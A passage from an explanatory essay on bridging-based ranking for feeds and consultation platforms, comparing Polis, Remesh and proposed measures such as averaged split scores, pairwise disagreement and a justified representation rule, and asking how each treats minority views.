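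Even that small link may not come from friendly contact. People with many pleasant encounters across group lines may have fewer unpleasant ones, and the unpleasant ones may be what moves people to protest. When Reimer and Sengupta accounted for negative contact, positive contact was no longer associated with the three outcomes. *Building Social Cohesion Through Intergroup Contact* also mentions settings where researchers failed to reproduce the original effect.

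What people say during the contact seems to matter. Shum et al. (2025) review experiments in which the dampening effect on collective action disappeared or reversed when a member of the advantaged group openly condemned the inequality during a friendly conversation. Contact can also win a movement allies. *Friendship Diversity and Adolescents’ Civic Action and Commitment to Social Change* cites evidence that members of advantaged groups who have friends in disadvantaged ones become more supportive of social change.

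These studies concern conversations and friendships, so they are only indirect evidence about feeds. But they suggest that a feed full of reassuring common ground is riskier for a disadvantaged group than one in which people from both sides acknowledge a grievance. A simple bridging score would probably favour the reassuring feed, because more people can approve of it. Researchers could test this in a feed trial by asking members of disadvantaged groups how much injustice they perceive and how willing they are to protest, as well as how they feel about the other side.

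### What bridging's proponents reply

Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging should make conflict more constructive without interfering in the substance of a dispute, an aim that peacebuilders call "conflict transformation". They add that diverse approval requires each side to react positively, which people can do without agreeing. For example, a reader who opposes police reform could approve of a fair and well-written case for it.

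This argument supports the goal more than the score. Some readers reward a good argument for a position they reject, but many won't, which lowers its score. Whether a bridging feed would show the case for police reform therefore depends on how people use the approval button. A platform can influence that through the question it asks. "Did this help you understand the other side?" would probably draw more approval from opponents than "Do you like this?"

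Ovadya and Thorburn also concede much of the political objection. They accept that destructive conflict may sometimes drive social change, that some divides may not be worth bridging, and that directing attention does nothing about economic inequality or historical injustice. They add that bridging could harm a minority when people on the left and right share a prejudice against it. If 70% of each side approve of a hostile post about a group that makes up 5% of users, the post scores 0.70 even if every member of that group rejects it.

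Their answer to the shared prejudice is to put additional limits on what a system may promote, but they do not specify the limits. A bridging score could not determine these limits, because both sides approve of the prejudice. A platform would need a separate rule against attacks on vulnerable groups, or would have to count the targeted group among those whose approval matters.

They also point out that companies rarely scrutinize engagement ranking this closely before using it. It is fair to ask for a comparison with existing feeds, which can also hide minority views, and a later test of comment ranking provides one.

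### Counting every divide

Polis scores each comment across a few groups, so it misses a minority that cuts across those groups, much as X's model misses the trust divide. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij et al., 2026) proposes using many divisions instead of one. Every comment splits the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. The method scores a comment across each split that the other comments create, then averages the scores.

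A consultation might include one comment that splits left from right and another that splits people who trust institutions from people who don't, with all four combinations equally common. Everyone who trusts institutions, and nobody else, approves of comment P, while half of each combination approves of comment Q. If a comment's score on a split is the lower of the two groups' approval rates, both comments score 0.50 on the left-right split. On the trust split, P scores 0 and Q still scores 0.50. The averages are 0.25 for P and 0.50 for Q, so P's score reflects a division that a fixed left-right partition would miss.

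The average depends on what people choose to write about. If nine comments split left from right and only one splits people by trust, P's average rises to 0.45 and the trust divide hardly affects it. The concerns of a small group would also carry little weight if they produced few comments. Blair and colleagues assume that contentious issues attract more comments. They also suggest giving some splits more weight, with moderators or a language model judging which comments raise a substantial issue. Whoever set those weights would have considerable influence over which minorities counted.

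Whether a minority view is suppressed also depends on how a system combines the groups' approval rates. Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of a comment, and the 100 are split into groups of 70 and 30. Remesh, a consultation platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, uses the lower of the two approval rates as the score. That score is highest when 60% of each group approves, or 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one. Polis multiplies the two rates, so its score is highest when 30 people in each group approve (43% × 100% = 0.43, compared with 60% × 60% = 0.36). With the same total support, Polis therefore gives a higher score to the comment that the whole minority approves of, even though most of the majority does not.

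Blair and colleagues offer two measures. The first takes the lower of the two groups' approval rates in each split, or a softer version of that minimum, and averages it across all the splits. The second, pairwise disagreement, adds up how often each pair of people who approve of a comment disagree about other comments. A comment scores well on this second measure if it has many supporters who otherwise have little in common.

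The two new measures were tested on surveys in which French voters marked every presidential candidate they approved of. In 2007, 47% of 2,836 voters approved of François Bayrou, a centrist whose supporters came from across the political range. Both measures ranked him first of 12 candidates, with the averaged measure using the strict lower rate. The Polis method ranked him 11th because of how its software happened to group the voters.

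The new measures were also less affected by missing votes. Half of the public Polis datasets contain less than about 15.5% of the possible votes. When Blair and colleagues hid votes in the French data to mimic the gaps left by Polis's comment routing, the new rankings stayed close to those from the full data. At low vote rates, the Polis ranking tended to be negatively correlated with its full-data ranking.

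The three methods each chose a different comment when applied to real votes from a Polis consultation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage. The averaged lower rate chose a comment that every business should pay a livable wage (63% approval), Polis chose a warning that higher prices would keep customers away (59%), and pairwise disagreement chose a general statement that something had to be done about income inequality (72%). There is no correct answer to check these against, but the last choice suggests that counting more divides does not by itself stop a vague comment from winning.

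None of these measures guarantees that a minority will be represented. They identify statements with broader support, so a comment that matters to only one group will still rank low.

### Guaranteeing groups a place

Revel and colleagues change how the platform selects the whole list instead of how it scores each comment. They borrow a rule called justified representation from the theory of committee elections. If a platform shows five comments, any fifth of the users is large enough to deserve one if they all approve of the same comment. The list must then include a comment that at least one of them approves of. Within that limit, the platform can choose the comments with the highest scores for bridging, engagement or anything else.

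To compare this with pure bridging, suppose there are 100 users, 70 in group A and 30 in group B, and five places for comments. The same 56 people in A (80%) and 9 in B (30%) approve of each of five broad comments, so each comment has a bridging score of 0.30. A sixth comment describes a problem that affects only B. All 30 members of B approve of it and nobody in A does, so it scores 0.

| Comments shown | Total bridging score | People in A who approve of at least one | People in B who approve of at least one |
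|---|---|---|---|
| Five broad comments | 1.50 | 56 | 9 |
| Four broad comments and B's comment | 1.20 | 56 | 30 |

Pure bridging fills the list with broad comments and leaves 21 members of B without a comment they approve of. These 21 are more than a fifth of the users and all approve of the same comment, so the representation rule requires the list to change. Swapping in their comment lowers the total bridging score by a fifth and raises the number of people with a comment they approve of from 65 to 86. The other 14 people, all in A, are too few for the rule to require a comment for them.

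The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If two of the 21 had also liked one of the broad comments, only 19 people would have been left out, and the rule would have allowed the platform to hide B's comment. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule permits some perverse lists, but they cite research in which the usual selection methods did not produce any.

In theory, if we assume nothing about what users like, a representative list of five comments may have only a fifth of the best possible bridging score. The worst case is less severe if users fall into two groups and each group has a comment that all its members approve of. Two comments are then enough to represent everyone, and the platform can fill the other three places with the highest-scoring comments, so the list keeps at least three-fifths of the best possible score.

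Revel and colleagues measured the loss from enforcing the representation rule, using comments about campus protests from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments without the rule and then eight with it. They chose comments by engagement, by approval in whichever group (left, centre or right) approved least, or by Jigsaw's classifiers for qualities such as compassion and reasoning.

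| Comments selected by | Questions where the rule was already met | People with nothing they approve of, before | After | Average ratio of original to new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 30% | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Jigsaw classifiers | 100% | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Ranking by diverse approval broke the rule on half of the questions, which is direct evidence that pure bridging can leave out sizeable groups with a shared view. But engagement ranking, which bridging would replace, broke it more often and left slightly more people unrepresented, so bridging was no worse for minorities in this dataset. Applying the rule fixed most of the problem, lowered the bridging score by about 6%, and never required more than two of the eight places.

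The success of the Jigsaw classifiers is surprising, since they ignore who approves of a comment. Revel and colleagues suggest that comments the classifiers score highly appeal to a wider range of people than the three political groups capture. The result may also be an artefact of the data, because participants voted on only a few comments each and Remesh's software estimated the remaining votes. The software may have overestimated approval for longer comments, which the classifiers also tend to favour. The researchers did not show the new lists to anyone, so they could not test how users would respond.

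The rule suits comment sections better than Community Notes, where a guarantee based on group size would entitle a large enough group to publish a false correction. In a comment section, a large enough group that shared a hateful view would still get a place, unless other rules had already removed its comment. A platform would also have to decide whose approval counts, because fake accounts could make up a fifth of the users under an obscure post.

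Very small minorities would gain little from it. A group that made up one in a thousand users could claim a place only in a list of a thousand comments, which few people would read to the end. Such a group would benefit more from its own discussion, where its members made up a large share of the participants.
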